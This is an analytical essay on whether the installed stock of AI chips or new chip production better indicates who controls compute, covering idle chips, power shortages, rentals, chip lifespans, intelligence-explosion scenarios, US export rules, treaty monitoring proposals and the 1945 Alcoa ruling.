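Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If 12 to 16 million of them were working, the other 4 to 8 million were idle. Eight million is more than Google, the largest owner, had in total. Which end of the range is closer depends on how long installation takes. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months after delivery to start earning money, and by late 2025 the wait was down to weeks, as Epoch AI notes. But Nvidia may record a sale before a cloud company takes delivery, such as when it sells chips to a server maker, which lengthens the delay between the recorded sale and the chips working.

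The share of chips sitting idle is high mainly because sales are growing fast. If the total number of chips ever sold triples each year, a three-month delay between sale and use means that 24% of them are not yet working. If the total grows by 30% a year, the same delay leaves only 6% idle.

A delay that affects only Birch does more harm than one that everyone shares. Suppose production triples yearly and Birch's rivals switch on their chips at once, while Birch takes three months. The chips Birch switches on today were made when production was about three-quarters of its current level, so its 60% of new production becomes only 53% of newly working compute. If Birch takes six months, it gets 46%, and it would never reach a majority of working compute while that growth lasted, despite buying most new chips.

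### Chips without power

A shortage of electricity is the most likely cause of a long delay. The chips Epoch AI counted when it launched its sales data would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting power for servers and cooling. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026.

Amazon has bought chips it can't yet run. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays Business Insider's account of internal emails, in which Amazon's cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly another $3 billion of racks each month after that. Some of its American sites did not have enough power, so Amazon put racks in warehouses, whereas it used to take ownership of them only when they reached a data centre. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for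 installing them all. A spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

The practice makes sense when chips are scarce, because rivals can't buy the racks in Amazon's warehouse. It is also fairly small in scale. At roughly $50 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt, the racks Amazon expected from August to October would need about 0.2 gigawatts, less than 1% of what the world added that year. Amazon could presumably install some of them quickly.

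Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company also had chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He blamed a lack of "warm shells", meaning empty data centre buildings that already have power.

The shortage could become much larger. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that through 2028 American developers will have about a third less electricity than they would need for the chips Morgan Stanley expects manufacturers to sell. By October, developers had not started building half of the large data centres they had announced for 2026. First-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline. SB Energy, which has contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data centres, much of it for OpenAI, had none in operation. Some of these figures are forecasts and others describe a single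 point in time, and Bryant notes that estimates of how much capacity developers will build vary widely.

If every buyer could run only two-thirds of its new chips, each buyer's share of new working compute would equal its share of purchases. But suppose all of Birch's data centres are in places short of power, so only Birch faces that limit, and its rivals have enough power. Of every 100 new chips, Birch buys 60 and runs 40, while its rivals buy 40 and run them all. Birch then has 60% of purchases but only half of new working compute.

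### First buyers and final users

Diversion changes who uses chips but doesn't necessarily leave any idle. All of the five largest hyperscalers except Meta rent out part of their compute, so counting chips by their first buyer overstates how much AI Microsoft can run for itself and understates how much OpenAI can run.

Companies that rent chips sometimes sublet them. In spring 2026, when older Nvidia chips were very hard to find, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces. By the end of the year, some developers were subletting because they had more compute than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which draws on brokers who arrange such deals. A lab's share of rented compute can therefore include chips that other companies are using.

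Smuggling gets chips to users the seller's government meant to exclude. In late November 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said a GB300 rack reported in Shanghai was a sample it had shipped to Malaysia under licence a year earlier, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how it got to China. The rack holds 72 chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, far too few to affect any country's share. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale weakens an export ban but still leaves China far behind.

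Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, and Epoch AI's ownership figures for China don't include those chips. In November 2026 the United States limited these companies' access to advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. SemiAnalysis expects the rule to send more chips to American data centres instead, according to Parekh's newsletter post on the rental market, *AI* (2026).

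### When a large share does not last

Suppose Birch gets 60% of new chips for only three months and then 25%. If the stock triples every year, Birch's share of it rises from 20% to a peak of about 30%, then falls slowly towards 25%. After 14 months, when Birch would have reached a majority under the original assumptions, it has 27%.

The table shows what happens if the 60% lasts longer before falling to 25%. As before, the retirement rate is 0.10.

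| Time at 60% of production | Share of the stock at the end of that time | Share one year later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30% | 27% |
| 6 months | 38% | 29% |
| 9 months | 44% | 31% |
| 12 months | 48% | 32% |
| 14 months | 50% | 33% |

Three months of heavy buying still helps Birch, because it doubles Birch's computing power while everyone else's grows by about 15%. But its larger share doesn't last, since its rivals get most of the much larger batches that follow. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, Birch's share would instead rise to 23% in the first three months and then slowly towards 25%, with no peak.

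Installation delays make a short surge harder to interpret. If everyone takes three months to install chips, someone who looked only at working chips would see Birch's share of compute keep rising for three months after its purchases had dropped.

China's large share of production collapsed after 2022. Companies can lose their share even faster when their leases are short. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice, Parekh writes, and Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so those chips equal about 4% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic chose to give up the chips, but SpaceX could have taken them back on the same terms.

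Longer contracts may not produce chips either. Nscale, a London start-up, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with compute. Bryant reports that if Nscale misses its delivery dates, Anthropic may be able to cancel "without liability". Cancelling would protect Anthropic's money, but Anthropic would still have to find the compute elsewhere. Patel's forecast for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2027 depends largely on such contracts.

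A buyer that gets the same number of chips each year also loses share when production grows. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. If a buyer got 60% of the chips in 2026 and the same number in 2027, its share would fall to 42%.

### Falling rents and dearer credit

The market for rented chips weakened in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". According to a Chinese summary of the report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. The summary attributes the fall to the new American export controls, which left a temporary surplus in the United States, and to expensive credit and slow data centre construction, which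 reduced AI companies' demand for chips.

The fall in these rents suggests that working compute had become less scarce, at least for some customers. If power were the only thing in short supply, rents should have risen, because a rented chip is usually already plugged in. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to $10–12, but Elon Musk said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Compute may therefore have become easier to get for start-ups but not for frontier labs.

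Cheaper compute makes it harder for a lab to keep a large share, because buyers who earn less from each chip can afford to compete. More expensive credit may have the opposite effect. If small cloud companies can't borrow and therefore cancel their orders, a buyer with plenty of cash gets a larger share of production without buying more chips. But the world's total would grow more slowly, so by the formula, the buyer would reach a majority later than it would with the same share in a boom.

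### Three ways for a chip to grow old

Physical failure and economic retirement both reduce the stock of working chips. A chip fails when it stops working. An owner retires a chip that still works when the money or electricity it uses would be better spent on something else. Accounting depreciation is easy to confuse with these, but it only spreads a chip's purchase price over the years its owner expects to use it and doesn't reduce the stock.

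Few owners publish how often their accelerators fail, so there is little evidence on how long the chips physically last. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* cites an unnamed Google architect who in 2024 estimated a data centre GPU's service life at one to three years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that A100s sold six years ago are still running at full utilisation. If chips failed at a steady rate and lasted three years on average, only about 14% of those A100s would still be working. Kress's remark makes such a short life less plausible but doesn't rule it out, because she didn't say how many of the chips had failed.

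Owners' accounts are not much better evidence. Amazon shortened the assumed life of its servers in 2025, and Meta lengthened its own in the same quarter, according to Hashrate Index, an industry blog. These decisions can have large effects on profits. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and depreciates them evenly, it records a cost of $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three, even though the chips do the same work in both cases.

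In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry publicly accused hyperscalers of understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, by assuming that chips last five or six years when Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every year. Kress's remark about the A100s was a reply to him. CoreWeave has since supplied stronger evidence for long lives. It signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model came out, and had earlier re-rented a returned batch of H100s at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave needs lenders to believe that chips last, and the A100s may be newer than 2020. But the contract is better evidence than an accounting assumption, because a customer has agreed to pay for the chips.

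A new generation of chips can also reduce what older chips earn without making them worthless. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, cites SemiAnalysis figures in which the H100's hourly rent fell 57%, from $6.62 in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. But demand for old chips was already recovering by then. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* reports a rise since October 2025, and when SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in the spring, half the providers it asked had sold out.

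By late November 2026, H100 rents had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), which adds that the rise may reflect tighter credit. A company that can't borrow enough to buy new chips may rent old ones, so high rents for old chips don't necessarily mean that they have kept up with new ones. The late-2026 fall in rents also affected older chips. The H200's rent dropped 16% from its peak in early November, compared with 24% for the newer B300 since mid-October.

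On this evidence, Burry was wrong to expect older chips to lose their earning power so soon, at least up to 2026. He could still be right about later years, when many more new chips will be competing with the older ones.

### When scarce power retires old chips

When power is plentiful, an owner should keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. If an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, running it costs 14 cents an hour. That is a twentieth of the February 2026 rent, so rents would have to fall by about 95% before electricity alone made the chip worth switching off.

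When power is scarce, an old chip may occupy a connection that a new one could use. On the same assumptions, a megawatt runs about 700 H100s, which earn nearly $18 million a year. SpaceX has charged $25–40 million per megawatt per year, so replacing the H100s might bring in another $7–22 million a year. New servers and networking cost about $50 million per megawatt, so the swap would take two to seven years to pay for itself. This helps explain why owners have kept so many old chips running.

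An owner that already has unpowered racks in a warehouse has much more reason to replace old chips, since it has already paid for the new ones. Bryant writes that BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research group, suggests removing older chips to run new ones before new sites open. But the building often prevents a swap, because many older data centres can't provide the liquid cooling and much higher power per rack that the newest racks need. At those sites, a power shortage makes old chips more valuable, because only they can use the available electricity.

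Removing a chip from one data centre does not necessarily remove it from the world's stock. Used A100s sell for roughly $7,800–18,900, according to Hashrate Index, so someone with spare electricity may buy them. The chips then count towards the buyer's stock instead of the seller's.

### Does a durable stock protect rivals?

Long-lasting chips let Birch's rivals keep their computing power, but do little to preserve their share when the total is growing fast. The table shows what share of the world's stock today's chips would make up a year from now, for different average chip lifespans.

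| Average life of a chip | Stock triples yearly | Stock does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 33% | 100% |
| 10 years | 30% | 90% |
| 3 years | 24% | 72% |
| 1 year | 12% | 37% |

If the stock tripled every year and no chips wore out, Alder would keep its majority less than three weeks longer than before. If the stock did not grow, Alder would keep its majority for almost seven years with chips that lasted ten years on average, but for only about two years with chips that lasted three years.

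Rivals may get more protection from the powered buildings that house their old chips. If Alder switched a quarter of its electricity to new chips that did four times as much work per watt, its computing power would grow by 75% without using more electricity. It would still have to buy the chips, and its buildings would have to support them. But a rival short of power could have the new chips and be unable to run them.

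## When do the chips already installed matter more than new production?

Which measure gives the better warning depends on the decisive period, the time an actor needs to turn a lead in compute into an advantage that others can't reverse. Alder starts with three times Birch's computing power, and Birch needs 11 months to overtake it. If the decisive period were six months, Birch would catch up too late, so the share of installed chips would be the better measure. If it were three years, Alder's early lead would matter little, and the share of new production would be better.

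An actor's share of all the computing done since the start of that period may matter more than its share of the chips at the end, because early research also counts. The table shows both shares, assuming that the stock of chips triples every year and new chips start running as soon as factories make them.

| Length of the decisive period | Alder's share of chips at the end | Birch's share of chips at the end | Alder's share of all computing done | Birch's share of all computing done |
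|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 55% | 30% | 57% | 26% |
| 6 months | 51% | 38% | 55% | 31% |
| 1 year | 46% | 48% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 years | 42% | 56% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 years | 41% | 59% | 42% | 56% |

Birch's total computing passes Alder's only after about 19 months.

Real actors' shares of installed chips and new production are closer together than Birch's, so their installed shares would change less. Dylan Patel's figures on the Dwarkesh Podcast imply that OpenAI and Anthropic will have about 23% of the world's computing power at the end of 2026 and take about 45% of new capacity in 2027. If the world's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, three months of buying at that rate would raise their share of the total to about 28%.

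The table also overstates the effect of new production, because it leaves out delays. A change in who gets wafers takes about a quarter to affect chip sales, and installation can take another quarter. An actor that won a majority of wafers on the first day of a six-month decisive period would have almost none of the resulting chips installed by the end.

Chips that are already running can switch tasks at once. Labs have used about 40% of their compute to serve customers, so a lab that stopped serving them could devote two-thirds more compute to research overnight. At the world's 2.6-fold yearly growth, new chips would take more than six months to provide the same increase. The lab would lose its revenue, but it might accept that for a few months. It could probably also keep its rented chips for that long. SpaceX, for example, must give Anthropic 90 days' notice to take chips back. For a short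 decisive period, counting chips by user therefore makes more sense than counting them by owner.

### Three feedback loops

The decisive period could be short if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips.

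The software loop needs no new hardware. Its main delay is training a new leading model, which takes roughly three months, though improving an existing model takes much less time. Since AI companies already have the data and workflows, Davidson and colleagues expect them to automate this loop first.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories can start making a new design within weeks, but they need much longer to make enough chips to add much to the existing stock. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it takes 12 months to make as many chips as already exist, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. If the stock's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, it doubles in about eight months. New manufacturing processes take longer, because factories have to install them first.

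The chip production loop is the slowest. Robots would have to mine the materials, build the factories and run them, and a new factory takes years to build.

| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate progress by itself | More useful measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Months, to train models | About 50% | Installed stock |
| Better chips | Many months, to make the new chips | About 65% | New production, with the stock still important early on |
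| More chips | Years, to build factories | About 80% | New production and control of factories |

The chances are Davidson and colleagues' "very rough" estimates, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. A loop accelerates progress if doubling the work put into it more than doubles what comes out. For software, the estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, each past doubling of research spending and effort has brought about five doublings of computing power per dollar. The software loop, which most favours the installed stock, is the fastest but also the least certain to keep going.

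New production would have time to matter even in an extreme version of the chip technology loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' speed and halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But at 2.6-fold yearly growth, chips made during the first two years would supply almost nine-tenths of the world's compute by the end of them.

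The loops could also favour different actors at different times. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, AI software quickly becomes about a thousand times more efficient and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. Alder would benefit more from the software boom because it has more chips to run the better software on. Birch's hold on new production would matter more afterwards, unless Alder had already used its lead to take over.

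### Could AI research speed up on existing chips?

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that it could. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI can do expert research at about today's running costs, the compute that one of these companies already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would then find ways to run more and better copies on the same chips.

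Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues cite estimates suggesting that the workforce would grow faster. If those estimates are right and there is no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

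At 2.6-fold yearly growth, though, the world's stock of chips would more than quadruple in a year and a half, and chips installed before the acceleration began would make up only about a fifth of it. New production could therefore change who leads even during an explosion driven by software.

How much an early lead in chips helps can be worked out from an equation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

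dA/dt = δC^λ Aⁿ.

Here A is the efficiency of an actor's AI software, C is the compute the actor uses for research, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent n is above 1 if the feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress.

Suppose Alder and Birch start with equally good software, put the same fraction of their chips into research and cannot copy each other. If neither gets new chips, the time each needs to reach a given level of efficiency is proportional to 1/C^λ. Alder needs a third of Birch's time if λ is 1 and 58% of it if λ is 0.5. If both also get new chips and λ is 1, an actor's software depends on the total computing it has done since the start, so the table at the beginning of this section includes that total. In that case, progress that takes Alder three months takes Birch just over five. A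 two-month gap matters more when progress is fast, and according to the same paper, AI-driven research would widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

The usual objection is that researchers have to test their ideas on chips, so millions of AI researchers would be waiting for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labs can substitute research labour for compute, using data on wages, staff and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity of substitution is above 1 if extra researchers can make up for scarce compute and close to 0 if they can't.

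The result depends almost entirely on how Whitfill and Wu count compute. Counting raw research compute gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes a software explosion plausible. When they instead count how many experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity falls to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without more experiments. Neither result is strong evidence, because they had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, and think much depends on whether labs can learn what works in large models from small experiments.

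If experiments do limit progress, Alder still has an advantage, because it can run more of them. But progress would depend more on new chips, and the decisive period would probably last longer, giving Birch time to catch up.

For now, the software loop does not seem strong enough to sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that to sustain it, each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the effect since coding agents appeared at 9%, though it has been rising. Below 15%, AI research on a fixed stock of chips would slow down instead of accelerating.

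### How forecasts change the choice

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, expects the threshold to matter soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026).

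If these forecasts are right, the decisive period could begin while most of today's chips still matter. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, chips working in December 2026 would make up 59% of it in June 2027 and 35% in December 2027. Most of the rest would be chips that already have buyers, so counting today's stock plus contracted deliveries would be a better guide to who controls compute than the share of installed chips or the share of new production alone.

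Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of a software explosion in the next three years, on a roughly fixed pool of compute, at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even if the stock grew by only 30% a year until then, today's chips would supply less than 1% of the world's compute in 2040. If Erdil is right, we can infer almost nothing about who will lead from the present stock, and the most important chip factories may not have been built yet.

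The start date matters as well as the length. A three-month explosion at the beginning of 2029 would run mainly on chips made in 2027 and 2028, so shares of production in those two years would largely decide who entered it with the most chips. Production during the three months themselves would hardly affect it. Today's stock is the better measure only if the decisive period is short and starts soon.

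### When supply stops

A blockade of Taiwan, an embargo or an agreed halt to production could also make the existing stock more important. An actor's share of the stock changes only as new chips arrive, according to the conversion formula, so if production stops, stock shares stay fixed regardless of how large each actor's share of production was.

A blockade of Taiwan could come close to this, because most of TSMC's advanced factories are there. Suppose world production of AI chips fell by 90%, and an actor with 20% of the installed stock bought every chip still being made. It would need almost four years to hold a majority of the stock, compared with five months if the stock were tripling every year.

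After a halt, the shares would keep changing until companies had installed the chips they had already bought. With a three-month installation delay, Birch's share of working chips would rise from 20% to 30%, and Alder's would fall to 55%, still a majority. If the same halt came a year later, Birch would end up with a narrow majority. Alder would therefore gain from an early halt and Birch from a late one, which could make it hard for them to agree on a date.

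A very long halt would slowly weaken Alder, whose chips are older. But if 15% of Alder's chips and 5% of Birch's failed each year, Birch would still need about six years to match Alder.

An agreed halt might also cover AI development but not chip production. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development, and Christiano argues that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Chip factories could keep running during either pause. If such a pause lasted a year and the stock of chips tripled, Birch would start with a third of Alder's computing power and end with slightly more than Alder. A halt to chip production alone would instead preserve Alder's lead in computing power while AI research continued on the existing chips.

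### Denying chips to others

An embargo stops supply to one actor while others keep buying. Suppose Birch controls the factories, refuses to sell to Alder, and leaves idle the capacity that would have made Alder's chips. Birch gets no more chips than before, but it reaches a majority of the stock in 7 months instead of 14. If it could also make and use the chips Alder would have bought, it would need 5 months, so most of the time saved comes from denying Alder the chips.

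Denial takes time to work because Alder keeps the chips it already has. Three months into the embargo, Alder would still have nearly 50% more computing power than Birch. Knowing that Birch was due to overtake it two months later, Alder would have a strong reason to use its lead at once. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that the prospect of one state gaining a decisive military lead could push its rivals into preemptive action.

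An embargo can also hurt whoever imposes it, so Forethought considers gradual decoupling more plausible than a sudden end to trade. The leading country would withdraw from trade slowly enough for its output to keep growing, though at a lower rate than before.

American export controls are the main real-world example of denial. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tightening them and cites a study finding that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic argues that a lead in chips grows into a lead in AI, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Anthropic hopes the United States and its allies can secure a lead of 12–24 months by 2028. It has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

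There is only limited evidence so far that such a lead compounds. About seven times as much AI compute has gone to the United States as to China since 2022, yet Anthropic puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead. It attributes the small gap to distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) and to loopholes in the controls. If that is right, denying rivals chips is much less effective when they can still copy the software.

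Labs could make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves, but theft would remain possible. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an automated AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. If both sides had equally good software, the number of copies each could run would depend on its chips. During a short software explosion, those would be the chips already installed. A theft years earlier would give China time to build more, so continuing to limit its chip supply would matter more.

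Davidson and colleagues expect power to be spread more widely if progress depends on better chips as well as better software, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all control parts of the supply chain. These countries could also refuse to supply an American lab that was pulling ahead, but their refusal would come too late if the lab needed only a few more months on the chips it already had.

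## How have laws and treaties chosen between counting what exists and what is being made?

A government that limits other countries' supply of chips has to decide which chips count towards the limit. In January 2025, in the Biden administration's last week, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that counted them in four ways. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with listed exceptions. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, sorts countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could get chips easily, and China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. Every other country, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates,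 had a quota.

The Bureau measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The table converts the limits on that basis.

| Who faced the limit | Limit | H100-equivalents | Chips that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A middle-tier country | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Those licensed since the start of 2025, minus losses |
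| A company with "national" approval, in each country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Those exported to it since the rule took effect, minus losses |
| A company from the top tier with "universal" approval | 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and 7% in any one country there; for American companies, also 50% outside the United States | No fixed number | All the advanced chips it owned |
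| A buyer using the small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 | Those shipped in that calendar year |

The country quota is the hardest to classify. The legal text uses the term "cumulative installed base", but the Bureau would have counted only chips licensed since the start of 2025 and ignored everything exported earlier. Chips that failed or went abroad would have stopped counting. The quota was therefore a limit on a stock that started at zero. A country that already had 100,000 H100s could have gone up to 150,000, while a country with none could have reached only 50,000. One passage in the Bureau's commentary describes a count of chips licensed "in a given calendar year", but the binding text makes the count cumulative. The Bureau gave no reason for leaving out older chips. A likely reason is that many of them had needed no licence, so it had no record of where they were.

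A fixed quota tightens quickly when the world's stock is growing. Fifty thousand H100-equivalents were about 0.5% of the world's AI compute in early 2025 and would be about 0.05% by September 2027 if the world total reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by then. The company limits would have come closer to keeping pace, growing eightfold while the world total grew about tenfold. The Bureau based them on the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, then set them roughly 12 months behind that need. It wanted to keep frontier training out of these countries, so it cared more about the size of the largest cluster than about anyone's share of the world's chips.

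Only the location limits covered a company's whole stock of chips, both old and new. They were meant to keep the largest clusters where theft and diversion were less likely. The conditions published by the Bureau of Industry and Security required companies to report their chips twice a year, including any they had transferred but not yet installed, so racks in a warehouse would have counted. But the limits did not cap a company's share of the world's AI chips. A company could have owned nine-tenths of them and still complied if it kept enough at home.

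These limits were never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Much of the rule's text remained in the regulations, though. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, still described a "non-enforcement policy" in June 2026, and CustomsMobile, a trade reference site, still showed the location limits in its copy of the regulations, last checked on 26 August.

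### Half of what American customers have bought

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), used a ratio. It allowed case-by-case approval for selling Nvidia's H200, and chips of similar or lower performance, to China. The United States had previously presumed it would refuse such sales. An exporter has to show that the computing power shipped to China and Macau in a given product will be no more than 50% of the computing power American customers have received in that product since its launch.

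This is a running total of past shipments. It differs from the installed stock because it still counts chips that have since failed, and from annual production because it includes every year since the launch. The difference from annual production matters most for an ageing product. Suppose American customers bought 900,000 units of a chip over two years and then switched to a newer model. The maker could apply to send 450,000 to China the following year, which might be nearly all it made that year. If the cap had applied to each year's sales separately, the maker could have sent almost none.

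China could therefore get up to a third of the combined shipments of an eligible product, but a much smaller share of total computing power, because American customers can also buy newer chips such as the B200, which is too powerful to qualify. The ratio also leaves out Chinese-made and smuggled chips, so it can't by itself achieve one of the Bureau's stated aims, to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's.

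A separate condition on new production requires the exporter to certify that sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. The second promise does not mention high-bandwidth memory, so if a Chinese order used up memory that an American order needed, only the promise about delays would apply. The government allowed the sales for commercial as well as strategic reasons. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem".

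The rule that followed in November 2026 relies more on official judgement. It gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). It also covers sales to third-party data centres abroad and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

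### Comparing one year's chips

Studies written to influence these decisions often compare countries by the chips made in a single year. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared the computing power that the United States and China would get from chips made in 2026. It estimated that the United States would have a more than twentyfold advantage if there were no exports or smuggling, and that unrestricted H200 sales could cut this to less than sevenfold.

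A single year's chips are a sensible basis for an export decision, because the decision can't change who bought chips in the past. But the ratio of new chips is easy to misread as the ratio of what each country has. If the two countries' combined stock grew 2.6-fold in a year and the new chips split 20:1 in America's favor, the ratio of their stocks would rise from about 7:1 now to only 12:1 (ignoring retirements). A reader who took 20:1 as the overall American lead would overstate it by two-thirds.

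### Treaties that watch factories and data centres

Proposals for treaties on AI development usually cover both existing chips and new production. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described how inspectors could check compliance with an agreed rule on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare those records with the developer's account of the run. This only works if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit also proposed monitoring the supply chain to stop anyone from building up a large untracked supply.

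A 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, would require countries to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Inspectors would also monitor chip production to make sure new chips went only to those facilities.

Each kind of monitoring covers gaps in the other. A complete list of the world's data centres would miss most of the world's compute within a year. Factories are also much easier to watch, because they are few and hard to hide. But factory inspectors would learn nothing about chips sold before inspections began. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have taken to China would be enough for more than 40,000 clusters at the draft's 16-chip threshold. That gap would be serious for a treaty meant to prevent even one secret project, but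 would matter much less for one meant only to keep any country from getting a majority of the world's compute.

### Alcoa and the recycled metal

American courts faced a similar question about aluminium. The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the country's only producer of new aluminium ingot before the Second World War, and the government sued to end its monopoly. The Supreme Court could not hear the case because too many justices had to withdraw, so a federal appeals court in New York gave the final ruling in 1945, in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand.

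Alcoa's share of the market depended on whether the count included metal that dealers recovered from scrap and sold in competition with new ingot. It also depended on whether the count included the ingot that Alcoa used to make its own products.

| Recycled metal | Ingot Alcoa used itself | Alcoa's share |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded | Included | Over 90% |
| Included | Included | About 64% |
| Included | Excluded | About 33% |

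Hand wrote that a 90% share was enough for a monopoly, 64% was doubtful and 33% was certainly not enough. He chose the 90% figure, whereas the trial judge had used 33%.

Hand accepted that recycled metal competed with new ingot at any given moment and limited the price Alcoa could charge. But nearly all of it had once been Alcoa's ingot. When Alcoa decided how much ingot to make, it also helped determine how much scrap would return to the market years later, and it had good reason to take that into account. Hand concluded that, over a period of years, Alcoa controlled the recycled supply as much as it had controlled the new metal, even though it could only guess how much would return.

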